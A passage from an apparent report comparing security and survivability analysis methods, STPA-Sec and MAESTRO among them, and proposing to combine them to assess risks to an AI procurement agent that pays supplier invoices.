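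Each of the four methods starts somewhere different and depends on different information:

| Method | Starts from | Assumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable network analysis | The mission and its essential services | A known architecture and representative intrusions | Softspots and a Survivability Map that includes recovery |
| STPA-Sec | Unacceptable losses | A known control structure, including feedback | Unsafe control actions, scenarios that explain them and constraints |
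| MAESTRO | The layers of an agent's technology | Components that fit the layers and reasonably complete threat lists | Threats rated by likelihood and impact, with protections |
| Survivability Analysis Framework | The steps of a business process | People who can describe how the work is really done | Critical steps, the people and resources they need, and possible failures |

A company could use survivable network analysis to identify its essential services and STPA-Sec to identify unsafe actions. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting* (2017) similarly combines STPA-Sec with a "War Room", in which the people concerned explain the mission, and applies the combined method to a computer-controlled physical system.

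For the procurement agent, steps 1 and 2 have already established that paying invoices is essential and can wait two working days. This gives STPA-Sec a precise hazard: an approved invoice that is still unpaid two working days after the agent would normally have paid it. The analysts would then go through the control actions, starting with the four permissions needed to pay invoices, which account for 16 of the 32 questions. They could leave the other questions until later but should not drop them, since an email to the wrong supplier can still reveal confidential prices.

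The analysts would then check the scenarios against published attacks instead of drawing most of them from those attacks. Each unsafe control action would get a row in the Survivability Map, so the analysts would have to consider how to recover from a double payment as well as from a theft.

The two methods also fill gaps in each other. Switching off the agent is itself a control action, so STPA-Sec would prompt the analysts to ask whether staff might keep it off for too long. Step 2 sets the limit at six working days, with staff paying by hand in the meantime.

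STPA already puts late payment on the list of losses, but the list does not show which service can wait. The two teams in the wargame listed the same four losses in different orders, and STPA gives no way to decide which order is right. A company that already uses STPA would still gain from the tests in step 2, which give it reasons for its order.

The combination also separates work that lasts from work that soon goes out of date. RAND's *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis* recommends this separation, advising analysts to define a mission without mentioning any systems and to add those later. The company's need to pay its suppliers will probably outlast several models and tools, while the control structure has to change whenever the agent gets a new permission.

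The combination still needs an accurate diagram, because STPA-Sec relies on one as much as survivable network analysis does. It would also take longer than either method alone, and no published trial shows that it finds more serious problems. A company with little time could complete steps 1 and 2 and then use STPA-Sec only on the release of payments, because that is the one action that can both fulfil the company's mission and send its money to a thief.
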